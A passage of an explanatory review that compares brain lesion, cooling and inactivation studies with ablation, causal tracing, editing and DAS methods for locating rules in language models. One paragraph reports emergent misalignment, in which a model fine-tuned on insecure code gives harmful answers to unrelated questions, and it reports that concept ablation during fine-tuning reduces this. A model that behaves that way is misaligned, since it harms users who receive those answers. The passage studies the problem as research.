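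Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the two kinds of repair together. They ablated the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contribute most to retrieving the right name. The rest of the model made up for 0.97 logits of the loss. Heads known to suppress the predicted name accounted for 0.32 of this by suppressing it less, and changes in the remaining heads and MLP layers accounted for 0.51. The other 0.14 came from the normalisation step.

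Release therefore occurs, but it explains only a third of the repair in this case. The 0.51 can't all be attributed to recruitment, because it could include counterweights that the team hadn't identified as suppressors.

Repair was also much weaker in larger models. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models after ablations that each removed 0.5 logits of direct support for the right name. The 410-million-parameter model made up for all of it and ended slightly above its normal score, while the 12-billion-parameter model still lost 0.38 logits. The smaller model normally suppresses the right name by about 1.1 logits and the larger one by 0.2, so the larger model has less suppression to release. If this holds for other tasks, ablation may underestimate a component's importance less in large models than in GPT-2 small.

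### Silencing several parts together

Researchers usually deal with a hidden backup by silencing several parts together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. In an animal, each extra site needs another implant or injection. Researchers therefore need a reason to test particular parts together. In mice, the two forelimb areas of motor cortex were an obvious pair. *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action* reports that silencing either area during a delay left the animals' discrimination intact. Silencing both during the response did more harm than silencing one, even when the light used to silence both was weaker.

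*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automatic search for sets of heads whose ablation would make a model's retelling of Cinderella, or its instructions for a sandwich, resemble the speech of people with aphasia. A classifier trained on real transcripts judged the results. The search ablated each head alone and ranked the heads by how aphasic the text became. It then ablated them cumulatively in that order until the classifier's probability of aphasia passed 50%, and restored every head that wasn't needed to stay above that level. The search reached its target in 38 of 42 settings.

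In the final sets, restoring any single head brings the probability back to 50% or below. This follows from the search procedure, which discards every head that fails this test, so it doesn't show that each head can restore normal speech by itself, as in the OR arrangement. Heads whose effects simply add up would also pass. If four heads each contribute 14 points, ablating all four gives 56%, and restoring any one gives 42%. To find out whether the heads back one another up, researchers would have to compare the effect of ablating them together with the sum of their separate effects. The search could also miss a dormant backup, because a head that has no effect when ablated alone starts near the bottom of the ranking.

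The same comparison would help explain results on the heads that carry task rules. Yin and Steinhardt found that ablating induction heads did little harm in larger models as long as the strongest function-vector heads stayed intact. Induction heads could hardly matter for these tasks, or function-vector heads could compensate for their loss. Ablating both groups together would help distinguish these explanations. If this did no more damage than ablating function-vector heads alone, the induction heads would probably be unimportant for these tasks. If the damage were much greater than the sum of the separate effects, each group would be partly compensating for the loss of the other.

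## Where a rule is stored and where it only passes through

Silencing part of a trained animal's brain can't test premise 4, that the part stores the rule rather than just passing it on. Researchers have learned more by silencing a part during training instead of afterwards, or by slowing it instead of stopping it.

### Silencing part of the brain while a rabbit learns

A rabbit blinks when a puff of air hits its eye. If a tone comes just before each puff, the rabbit eventually blinks at the tone too. In a standard version of the experiment, the tone lasts 350 ms and the puff fills the last 100 ms. The blink to the puff is a reflex and serves as a built-in control. If silencing a brain region stops the learned blink but not the reflex, the rabbit can still feel the puff and close its eye.

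In the learned blink, the tone reaches the cerebellum through the pontine nuclei in the brainstem. The interpositus nucleus, deep in the cerebellum, sends signals to the red nucleus, which acts on the motor neurons that close the eye. Destroying either the interpositus or the red nucleus abolishes the learned blink but spares the reflex, so lesions in trained rabbits don't show which one stores the memory.

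Krupa, Thompson and Thompson (1993) injected muscimol into either the red nucleus or the interpositus during six days of training, in rabbits that had never heard the tone before. Neither group blinked at the tone during those six days. When training continued without the drug, the rabbits whose red nucleus had been silenced blinked at the tone from the beginning, as reliably as fully trained animals. Those whose interpositus had been silenced learned no faster than rabbits with no earlier training.

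The first group had formed the memory while the red nucleus was silent, so the memory must be somewhere else. Clark, Zhang and Lavond (1992) had already found that rabbits learned nothing while the interpositus was cooled, and Clark and Lavond (1993) found that rabbits learned normally while the red nucleus was cooled. The two methods have different side effects, so their agreement makes an artefact less likely.

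Thompson and Krupa (1994), in *Organization of Memory Traces in the Mammalian Brain*, bring these results together with two others:

| Silent during training | Blink to the tone during training | Blink to the tone once the part worked again |
|---|---|---|
| Motor nuclei that close the eye | None | Fully learned |
| Red nucleus | None | Fully learned |
| Fibres leaving the interpositus | None | Fully learned |
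| Interpositus and the cortex above it | None | No sign of learning |

With the motor nuclei silenced, the rabbits couldn't blink even at the puff, yet they learned normally. The test works because the puff arrives whether or not the rabbit blinks. A monkey learning antisaccades, however, gets a drink only after it makes the right eye movement. If researchers silenced a relay during that training, the monkey would get few drinks and might learn nothing, which would make the relay look like the place where the rule is stored.

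### Could the interpositus be an earlier relay?

If an animal can't learn while a part is silent, the part may store the memory, but it may also pass on something that the real store needs. Comparing silencing during learning with silencing after it narrows the options:

| Role of the part | Can the animal learn while it is silent? | Can a trained animal perform while it is silent? |
|---|---|---|
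| Store | No | No |
| Relay on the way to the store | No | No |
| Relay on the way out of the store | Yes | No |
| Needed only for teaching | No | Yes |

The red nucleus fits the third row. The interpositus fits both the first and the second, so these two tests can't separate them.

Blocking the output fibres of the interpositus helps show whether it stores the learning or only relays signals to a store further along. If it were only a relay, blocking its output should also have prevented learning, but the animals still learned and only the learned blink was blocked. Krupa and Thompson (1995), in *Inactivation of the superior cerebellar peduncle blocks expression but not acquisition*, found the same when they silenced the main output tract. Thompson and Krupa acknowledge another possible explanation, which they consider very unlikely. The interpositus might send signals to an unknown structure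 through fibres that the drug missed, and that structure might send something essential back.

Rabbits trained with the interpositus silenced kept no benefit from that training. They should have kept some if the memory formed before the signal reached the cerebellum.

Researchers found separate evidence by training rabbits with weak electrical stimulation of the pontine nuclei in place of the tone. As the rabbits learned, the current needed there to trigger a blink fell by orders of magnitude, while the current needed in the interpositus stayed the same. The connections that became stronger therefore lie between the two sites.

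Recordings from trained rabbits also show that the signal travels from the interpositus to the red nucleus. Neurons in the interpositus fire in a pattern that anticipates the learned blink. This pattern remains when the red nucleus is silenced, but silencing the interpositus eliminates a similar pattern in the red nucleus.

In one apparent exception, the result may have depended on exactly where the drug was injected. Welsh and Harvey (1991) trained rabbits to blink at a light, then gave them one session with a tone, with lidocaine injected to silence the interpositus. After the drug wore off, the rabbits responded to the tone almost as well as trained animals. Thompson and Krupa reply that rabbits trained with a light learn a tone quickly anyway, as the undrugged controls did. They add that the needle may have been too deep. If the drug reached the fibres below the interpositus but not the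 nucleus itself, it would have stopped the blink without stopping the learning.

### What remains in doubt about the cerebellum

The main objection is that silencing the interpositus may disturb the rest of the circuit, as silencing Nif disturbed HVC in the songbird. Bracha, Zbarska and colleagues (2009), in *The cerebellum and eye-blink conditioning*, point out that the circuit's neurons are constantly active and connected in loops, so a change in background activity might prevent learning no matter where the memory forms.

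Blocking the output fibres gives a partial answer, because it should deprive the rest of the brain of much the same background activity, yet the rabbits still learned. A disturbance that prevents learning would therefore have to act within the cerebellum or travel along fibres that the drug missed.

However, the interpositus seems to do more than store this one association. *Intermediate cerebellum and conditioned eyeblinks* reports that muscimol there also severely impaired rabbits' ability to keep their eyelids closed, and proposes a hybrid of the learning and performance accounts. Bracha and colleagues conclude from newer methods that learning changes several regions, some outside the cerebellum.

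"The cerebellum" is also a fairly broad answer to where the memory is stored. Muscimol that prevented learning covered only about 2% of the cerebellum's volume, but this included both the interpositus nucleus and part of the cortex above it. In earlier work, silencing the cortex after each training session stopped the memory from consolidating, or becoming lasting, while silencing the nuclei didn't. But the cortex normally inhibits the nuclei, so silencing it might have disrupted a memory in the nuclei by making them overactive. In *Memory Consolidation in the Cerebellar Cortex*, Kellett, Fukunaga and colleagues (2010) therefore silenced both at once, which kept the nuclei from becoming overactive. Consolidation still failed, so the cortex seems to contribute something essential to the stored memory.

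The evidence for a store in the cerebellum is strong, though the review *The Role of Cerebellar Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability, Synaptic Plasticity, and Perineuronal Nets* notes that the idea is "not universally accepted".

### A region that teaches but doesn't store

Rat motor cortex fits the last row of the table of roles. In *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing*, Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015) removed motor cortex either before or after rats learned a precisely timed sequence of movements. Rats that lost it before training never learned the sequence, while those that lost it afterwards performed the sequence on their first day back, each in its own distinctive way. Kawai and colleagues suggest that motor cortex trains deeper structures, which then produce the movements without it.

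Silencing the region only during learning would therefore have led us to conclude, wrongly, that the skill was stored there. Muscimol in trained rats would have led to the same mistake, because it disrupted a skill of this kind. Only the lesion after training showed that the skill was stored elsewhere.

The striatum, a large structure beneath the cortex, may have a similar role in another task. In *Striatum supports fast learning but not memory recall*, Reinhold, Iadarola and colleagues (2025) taught mice to reach for food when given a cue. Briefly suppressing the striatum with light stopped the mice from learning, but, as the title indicates, they didn't need it to recall what they had learned.

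Motor cortex matters more when the correct order of movements keeps changing. In *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution*, Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues (2024) trained rats to press three levers in a set order. One group always had the same order, while another had a new order every six trials. Lights showed the new order for the first three trials, and the rats had to remember it for the other three. This second task is close to rule-following, because the levers and movements stay the same while the correct order changes.

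After losing motor cortex on both sides, five of the six rats that pressed levers in a fixed order returned to their old performance within days. The seven rats whose order changed fell to about chance level, 1 in 12, and hadn't recovered a month later. They could still press single levers, and most of their errors came from turning to the wrong lever.

Animals with motor cortex lesions failed both when lights cued the order and when they had to remember it, so the lesion didn't just remove their memory of the order. Motor cortex probably helps turn a cue or a memory into the right series of movements. In monkeys with area 46 cooled, by contrast, a coloured cue restored most of their accuracy.

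When rats practised a fixed order of three presses alongside changing orders, the fixed order came to depend on motor cortex too. This complicates any claim about location, because the same three presses can rely on different parts of the brain depending on what else the animal has learned. Mizes and colleagues suggest that deeper structures take over a sequence only if each movement reliably predicts the next.

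A lesion that seems not to affect a well-practised behaviour may still matter in a situation the researchers didn't test. Lopes, Nogueira and colleagues (2023), in *A robust role for motor cortex*, had rats cross an obstacle course. Rats without motor cortex crossed it normally on repeated trials but were clearly impaired when the obstacles unexpectedly collapsed.

### Slowing a region to find what sets the timing

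Mild cooling slows neurons without silencing them. This can distinguish a brain region that generates the timing of a behaviour from one that passes that timing on, even when the behaviour needs both.

The song of a zebra finch is a good test case. HVC sends signals to a region called RA, which drives the neurons that control the vocal organ. Suppose HVC works through the song in steps that each take a time $\tau$, and RA adds a fixed delay $d$. Sound number $n$ then occurs at

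$$t_n = n\tau + d$$

and the time between sounds $n$ and $m$ is

$$t_m - t_n = (m-n)\,\tau$$

The delay $d$ cancels out. If cooling makes each step in HVC 20% longer, a 600 ms song stretches to 720 ms. If it lengthens RA's delay from 10 to 12 ms, the song starts 2 ms late and still lasts 600 ms. Completely silencing either region could ruin the song, so it wouldn't reveal this difference.

Long and Fee (2008), in *Using temperature to analyse temporal dynamics in the songbird motor pathway*, cooled HVC on both sides with a small electrical device on the surface of the brain. All ten birds sang 17% to 45% more slowly, but the sounds hardly changed. Over the first 6.5 °C of cooling, the song lengthened by an average of 2.83% per degree. The details within syllables, the gaps between syllables and the intervals from the start of one syllable to the start of the next all stretched by similar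 amounts. If some other region had set the timing of syllables independently, cooling HVC should not have changed the intervals between them.

Cooling RA by up to 10 °C also lengthened the song slightly in four birds. But the probe in RA cooled HVC too, by about 30% as much, or roughly 3 °C at the strongest setting. At 2.83% per degree, the cooling of HVC alone should lengthen the song by about 8.5%. When Long and Fee subtracted the effect expected from HVC's cooling, they found no evidence that RA's temperature affected the song's length (p > 0.20).

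This null result would mean little if the cold hadn't affected RA's neurons. In anaesthetised birds, Long and Fee found that cooling RA by 10 °C reduced its neurons' spontaneous firing 2.5-fold, but the bursts that HVC drives in RA remained just as frequent, as we would expect if RA follows a signal from elsewhere.

Cooling HVC on one side at a time slowed the song less than cooling both sides, and which parts of the song stretched depended on which side was cold. Control of the timing apparently switches between the hemispheres during the song, and silencing one side would have been a poor way to discover this.

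HVC may not generate the timing alone, because signals from RA travel through the brainstem and thalamus back to HVC. If this loop drove every burst in HVC, cooling RA would add a delay on each pass and stretch the song. Cooling RA didn't stretch the song, so the loop probably acts less often. Long and Fee suggest it might detect the end of one syllable and start the next.

### Shifting a rat's sense of time

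The same method has been applied to rats trained to report whether an interval is longer or shorter than 1.5 seconds. Gouvêa, Monteiro and colleagues (2015), in *Striatal dynamics explain duration judgments*, found that activity in the striatum ran faster on trials when rats judged an interval to be longer. Silencing the striatum with muscimol made the rats less sensitive to duration. This shows that they need the striatum for the task, but they might do just as badly if the clock were elsewhere and silencing the striatum only made it harder to read.

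In *Using temperature to analyze the neural basis of a time-based decision* (2023), Tiago Monteiro and colleagues changed the temperature of rats' striatum instead. Cooling stretched the activity of its neurons over time and made the rats judge intervals as shorter, while warming did the opposite. Temperature didn't have a similar effect on how the rats moved, so the result isn't just a general slowing of behaviour.

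Suppose cooling makes an internal clock run 10% slow. An interval of 1.6 seconds then registers as 1.44, and the rat judges it short. General damage would make the rat's answers less consistent, but wouldn't by itself explain this shift or its reversal with warming. But a bias towards the "short" response could produce a similar shift. Repeating the experiment with a boundary of 3 seconds could help distinguish the two explanations. A slow clock should move the boundary about twice as far, while there is no particular reason to expect this from a response bias.

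A rule such as "look away from the light" has no natural speed, so cooling can't locate its source in the same way. Researchers would need some property of the rule that varies by degrees and that only its source controls. In language models they can vary the strength of a signal, as Ahmad and colleagues did to study compensation, but varying the signal in a component that only relays it also changes the answer by degrees.

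### Tracing a fact and editing it

The best-known attempt to find where a language model stores information concerns facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching. A model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The researchers add noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" so that the model loses the answer, then restore one internal state at a time from the normal run. Restoring MLP layers in the middle of the model, at the last token of the subject's name, was particularly effective at recovering the answer.

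Meng and colleagues proposed that these layers store facts. To test this, they edited the weights of one such layer to make the model give a new answer, such as a different city, and the edit worked. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) lists many other studies that check a proposed location by editing it.

Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing predicts where an edit will succeed. The strength of a layer's tracing effect did not predict which MLP layer was best to edit, and edits often worked in layers that tracing didn't pick out. They also tried variants of the editing problem, such as erasing a fact. Tracing was related to success in one variant, but knowing which layer had been edited predicted success far better.

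Layers add to a shared residual stream, so a later layer can outweigh an earlier one. Suppose layer 15 adds 3 logits in favour of "Seattle" over "Paris" and layer 20 adds nothing either way. An edit that makes layer 20 add 4 logits for "Paris" changes the answer, even though layer 20 did not contribute to the original one. So successfully editing a layer to supply a new answer doesn't show that the layer supplied the old one.

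Physiologists face the same problem with stimulation. According to Thompson and Krupa, stimulating the red nucleus makes even an untrained rabbit blink, although the red nucleus doesn't store the learned blink.

Hase and colleagues' result removes one of the main reasons for thinking that the traced layers store the information, though it doesn't refute causal tracing as a measure of what restoring a state does in a particular run. Tracing alone can't show that those layers store the information, because it can also pick out layers that only pass it along.

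Later work suggests that editing is even weaker evidence of location. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch (2025) searched for the best possible edit at each location they tested. They found that the best edits at randomly chosen locations could be as effective as adjusting the whole model. A successful edit therefore shows very little about where the model stores anything unless it is compared with equally well-optimised edits elsewhere.

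### Ablation while a model is being trained

Researchers can also ablate part of a model during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt et al., 2025) introduced one such method. Its purpose is to control what a model learns, not to find where the model stores it, but the procedure closely resembles the one used in rabbits.

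They first find directions in the model's activations that correspond to an unwanted concept. If $v$ is such a direction, with length 1, they replace each activation $h$ during training with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

which removes whatever $h$ contains along $v$. After training they stop the ablation and test the intact model.

One test concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Ablating the chosen directions during training cut such answers about tenfold, and the model still learned the narrow task. The harmful behaviour mostly stayed absent after the ablation ended. Similarly, the rabbits had not learned to blink at the tone while their interpositus was silenced, and still had to learn it once the region was working again.

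*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) describes an experiment that blocked one of two equally large sets of features while fine-tuning ClinicalBERT, a model for medical text. Blocking features related to patients' deaths made the model's predictions worse, while blocking features related to artefacts in the records improved them. Because the sets were the same size, the amount of interference alone can't explain the opposite effects. To show that the blocking affected learning and not just performance, researchers would need to compare the trained models with all their features restored.

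These experiments show that what a model learns depends on which directions are available during training. They say much less about location, because a model learns differently from a rabbit. The rabbit's cerebellum receives the puff as a teaching signal even when the rabbit can't blink. Gradient descent changes a weight only if the change would affect the model's error. If a weight $w$ affects a part $s$, which acts on the output only through a relay $r$, the gradient is

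$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial r}\cdot\frac{\partial r}{\partial s}\cdot\frac{\partial s}{\partial w}$$

where $L$ is the error. Ablating the relay fixes $r$ at a constant, so $\partial r/\partial s$ becomes 0 and $w$ doesn't change. The model learns nothing in $s$, even if that is where it would normally have stored the rule.

Silencing the red nucleus during training showed that the rule wasn't stored there. But the equivalent ablation in a model would make a relay look like the place where the rule is stored. If there is another route to the output, training may use it instead, and the model may then learn the task in a different place from usual.

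Researchers can run a more direct test in a model, because they can save all its weights before and after fine-tuning. They could put one layer's old weights back into the trained model and see whether the new rule disappears, then put that layer's new weights into the original model and see whether the rule appears. If both happen and the model still follows its other rules, that would be good evidence that the layer contains the lasting change. Several layers may share the change, so researchers would also have to swap layers in groups.

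This test doesn't apply to a rule that a model picks up from examples in a prompt, because in-context learning leaves no lasting change in the model. The function-vector heads may carry that rule while the model answers, but their weights store at most a general ability to use such rules, acquired during the original training.

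## Testing the method on systems whose workings are known

Nobody can look up where the "away" rule is located in a monkey's brain, so researchers cannot directly check a conclusion drawn from cooling part of the brain. Several teams have therefore tried the same methods on systems whose workings they already knew, including a computer chip and language models with extra pathways built in.

### A transistor for Donkey Kong

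In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the processor of an early Atari games console, a chip with 3,510 transistors. Engineers had reconstructed its wiring from microscope images so accurately that the simulation could run the original games. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall while forcing one transistor at a time to stay on. They counted a game as having failed if the processor never drew its first frame.

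| Games lost | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(These counts add up to 3,511, so one of them is probably off by one.)

Two transistors can form a double dissociation, where disabling one stops only Donkey Kong and disabling the other stops only Space Invaders, without either being dedicated to a game. Transistors make up simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. Donkey Kong may need one of these circuits before its first frame while the other two games don't, and a fourth game might need it as well. The rules of Donkey Kong are in its program, which the processor reads from memory one instruction at a time, and not in any of the transistors that Jonas and Kording tested.

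The premises that cause the most trouble in brain studies are fairly safe for the chip. The intervention is precise, the loss is specific to one game, and the chip can't reorganise. A transistor stuck on might still send false signals to its neighbours, so fixing it on isn't quite the same as removing it. The conclusion fails because of premise 4, that the part contains the rule.

Jonas and Kording suggest choosing tasks that make a loss easier to interpret, such as having the processor repeat a single arithmetic operation or run code that researchers control exactly. Suppose one program adds two numbers and another, otherwise identical, only copies them. If disabling a transistor stops only the adding program, that transistor probably belongs to the adder or carries signals to or from it. The antisaccade experiments are closer to this than the three games are, since Koval's two kinds of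 trial differed only in whether the coloured cue stayed on the screen.

Disabling larger units could also help. Jonas and Kording accept that disabling a whole graphics chip might reveal a rough division of labour, but they don't think this would amount to understanding the system. They also concede that a mammal's brain is far more specialised than the processor, so the brain may be an easier case. A language model uses the same weights for thousands of tasks, so it may be more like the processor.

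### Removing parts in combination

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, followed up this study with a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections that played Space Invaders. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person. They first removed every neuron and every connection, one at a time. Removing the connection from neuron 0 to itself did the most damage, yet removing neuron 0, which also removes that connection, did little harm.

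The wiring explains this. Neuron 0 makes the player do nothing. One input excites it, and the loop, its connection to itself, inhibits it. Without the loop, neuron 0 becomes so active that the player freezes. Removing the input as well restores normal play. This is the same kind of paradox as the Sprague effect in cats, in a network that can't adapt to damage.

To take such combinations into account, Fakhar and Hilgetag used the Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. Imagine switching on the parts of a system one by one, and noting how much performance changes when part $i$ joins. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average of this change over every possible order:

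$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\left[\,v(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}) - v(S_i(R))\,\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of parts, $R$ is an ordering of them, $S_i(R)$ is the set of parts that come before part $i$ in $R$, and $v(S)$ is performance when only the parts in $S$ work.

For an example with invented scores, take just the loop and the input to neuron 0, and leave the rest of the network intact:

| Working | Score |
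|---|---|
| Loop and input | 340 |
| Loop only | 340 |
| Input only | 150 |
| Neither | 340 |

If the loop joins first and the input second, the score stays at 340 throughout. If the input joins first, the score falls by 190, then rises by 190 when the loop joins. The loop's Shapley value is therefore (0 + 190)/2 = 95, and the input's is (0 − 190)/2 = −95. Removing the input alone changes nothing, so a researcher who removed one part at a time would have dismissed it. In the real network, Fakhar and Hilgetag likewise found a high positive value for the loop and a large negative one for the input.

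Hussein cooled two prefrontal areas separately and together, so their Shapley values can be calculated. For accuracy under the "toward" rule, the value is about 7.5 percentage points for area 46 and −7.5 for area 9/46d. Under the "away" rule, the values are 15 and 0, respectively. The negative value reflects the recovery of prosaccades when both areas were cooled.

Shapley values add up to the total effect of the parts, which the effects of single removals often don't. But they can hide how the parts work together. If accuracy is 90% with a rule and 20% without it, two parts get 35 points each whether either one is enough to apply the rule or both are needed. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* adds that a Shapley value covers a whole performance and doesn't show when each part contributed. The value therefore couldn't distinguish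 an area that holds a rule between trials from one that applies it when the light appears.

The calculation also quickly becomes impractical. The network's 51 connections have more than two quadrillion combinations, so Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orders for the neurons and 1,000 for the connections. Many of the sampled networks were missing most of their parts, and the average gives them as much weight as nearly intact ones. This may be why neuron 0 had the highest value of any neuron even though removing it from the intact network did little. The loop doesn't explain that ranking, because removing the neuron always removes both the loop and the troublesome input.

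Fakhar and Hilgetag recommend using single lesions to test specific hypotheses rather than to map functions. This sensible advice also applies to Shapley values, because the team had to examine the network's activity to learn why the loop mattered.

### A benchmark for language models

*MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares ways of finding circuits in five models. The correct circuit is known for one of them, because the researchers trained it to use a circuit they had specified to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John. Each method ranks the model's connections by importance. Its score is the probability that a connection in the circuit outranks one outside it, so a random ranking should score about 0.5.

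| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching of connections, averaged over several steps | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching of connections, single step | 0.73 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 |
| Attribution patching of whole components, single step | 0.30 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 |

All the patching methods in the table take their replacement values from another prompt. Surprisingly, exact patching did worst, even though attribution patching only approximates it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that, because exact patching is slow, they may have given it too few examples. Exact patching also measures each connection separately, which may poorly predict the effect of removing several together.

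Nobody knows the true circuits in the other four models, which range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. For these, the benchmark keeps a circuit, patches everything outside it and measures how far the model's preference for the right answer moves from normal, averaged over circuits of different sizes. Exact patching, which did worst at finding a known circuit, did best on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, with a distance of 0.02 compared with 0.75 for random circuits. The two results come from different models, but a method can reproduce a model's behaviour without finding the full circuit, because a circuit that leaves out one of two backups can still reproduce the behaviour perfectly.

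The benchmark has a public leaderboard, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition that used it. One team averaged the rankings from several methods. Another discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples of prompts. Both approaches matched or beat the strongest earlier methods on most of the tests their teams entered, but there was no clear overall winner. None of the new entries has a score on the model with the known circuit, so the competition shows progress in reproducing behaviour but not necessarily in finding the right parts.

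The benchmark also tests methods for locating a variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction to have the intended effect, generally did best among the methods Mueller and colleagues compared. In the competition, adding a non-linear step to DAS raised average accuracy in Llama from 58% to 70% when the variable was a city's country. But Arad and colleagues warn that flexible non-linear methods can find variables that the model doesn't have.

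Low scores are ambiguous too. When the variable was the carried 1 in two-digit addition, DAS reached only 54% on average in Llama. DAS may have failed to find the variable, or Llama may not add numbers by carrying.

### Planting a pathway the model never uses

Makelov and colleagues and Wu and colleagues had disagreed about whether DAS finds pathways that a model doesn't normally use. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, made the question testable by planting such pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The models chose a verb ("The keys near the cabinet" needs "are") or a pronoun ("The king from Paris said that" needs "he"). Each planted unit computes

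$$a(x) = \max(0,\; u \cdot x - b)$$

where $x$ is the input to an MLP layer and $u$ is a chosen direction. Liu and Chen set the threshold $b$ just above the highest value that $u \cdot x$ reached on any test prompt. The unit therefore stays at zero unless an intervention pushes the model beyond that value, in which case it can change the answer. Switching the planted units off shows whether a successful intervention depended on them.

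Some pathways were "visible", meaning that they pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. Others were "in-range", meaning that every neuron stayed within its own normal range and only the combination was unusual. The table shows the share of DAS's successes in which the planted pathway supplied more than half of the preference for the new answer:

| Model | Pronouns, visible | Verbs, visible | Pronouns, in-range | Verbs, in-range |
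|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0–7% | 17% | 7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% | 16% | 18% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% | 6% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% | 25% | 38% |

On the pronoun task, DAS usually confirmed the wrong account when a visible pathway was available. When Liu and Chen prevented it from using the part of the activation that carries the genuine signal in GPT-2, it still changed the pronoun in 12–26% of cases, and the effect always came mainly through the planted pathway. A high success rate for a trained direction is therefore weak evidence that the model itself uses that direction.

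### Which detectors notice

An obvious check is to measure how far the altered activation is from normal ones. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures did worse than guessing, scoring between 0.21 and 0.46 on the same kind of score as the benchmark, where guessing gets 0.5. The altered activations tended to be closer to normal in successes that relied on a planted pathway than in genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small change in the activation change the answer, while a genuine success often needs a larger one.

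Their own detector looks at later layers instead. It reruns the intervention with every later MLP neuron held within the range it has in normal runs that give the same answer, then measures how much of the preference for that answer disappears:

$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\left(0,\; \text{sign}(LD)\,(LD - LD_{\text{held}})\right)}{\text{median}\,|LD|}$$

$LD$ is the logit difference after the intervention, $LD_{\text{held}}$ is its value with the neurons held in range, and the median comes from normal runs. For example, the score is 0.5 if the logit difference is 3 after the intervention and 1 with the neurons held in range, and the normal median is 4.

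The detector scored 0.82 to 1.00 on visible pathways in every model. These high scores are unsurprising, because visible pathways work by driving neurons outside their normal range, which is what the detector looks for. On pathways that keep neurons within that range, it scored only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. A version that also compares combinations of neurons with normal combinations did better in most cases, but on pronouns in Qwen it scored 0.48, no better than guessing.

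Liu and Chen also trained DAS to avoid these pathways in GPT-2 by penalising directions that made later layers behave abnormally. On the pronoun task with visible pathways, the share of successes that came mainly from the planted pathway fell from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate dropped only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when DAS couldn't use the genuine signal, at least 92% of its remaining successes still came mainly from the planted pathway.

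Liu and Chen then applied their detector to the original models, which had no planted pathways. At most 0.8% of successes from ordinary patching and DAS depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. This favours Wu and colleagues' view that such pathways are uncommon in practice, at least for visible ones. The same test detected 80–94% of cases that relied on visible planted pathways but at most 2.6% of those that relied on in-range ones, so it provides almost no evidence about how common in-range pathways are.

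In Qwen, when the researchers kept DAS from using the most obvious signal for the verb, 49 of DAS's 154 successes depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. These might be natural examples of the problem, but the researchers cannot confirm this without a planted pathway to switch off.

### How far the results carry over

A failure on a known system proves that a kind of mistake is possible, but it doesn't show how common that mistake is elsewhere. In Jonas and Kording's simulated microprocessor, forcing any one of 1,560 transistors on stopped all three games, but they note that single cells are vital only in nervous systems much simpler than ours. Similarly, Liu and Chen's percentages measure how readily DAS uses a hidden pathway when one exists, not how often models contain one.

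Success is harder to generalise, because a model trained to contain a specified circuit may lack the backup and counteracting components that make ordinary models difficult to interpret. Liu and Chen's detector examines only MLP neurons at the last word, so it could miss a pathway that runs through attention heads. A good score is necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method on a large model or a brain, where the parts may interact in ways that the test model did not include.

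Fakhar and Hilgetag propose building a small network with the brain's known connections, training it on a task and silencing its parts in many combinations. Researchers could then silence only the most promising combinations in an animal. If the predicted deficit appeared, that would be evidence about the animal's brain, even if the network was crude.

None of these tests checks whether a method can distinguish a part that holds a rule from one that relays it. The benchmark counts every connection in the known circuit equally, whatever it does. A more relevant test would use a network built so that one part holds a switchable rule and another only passes it on. Researchers who didn't know which was which would have to identify them by ablation and patching.
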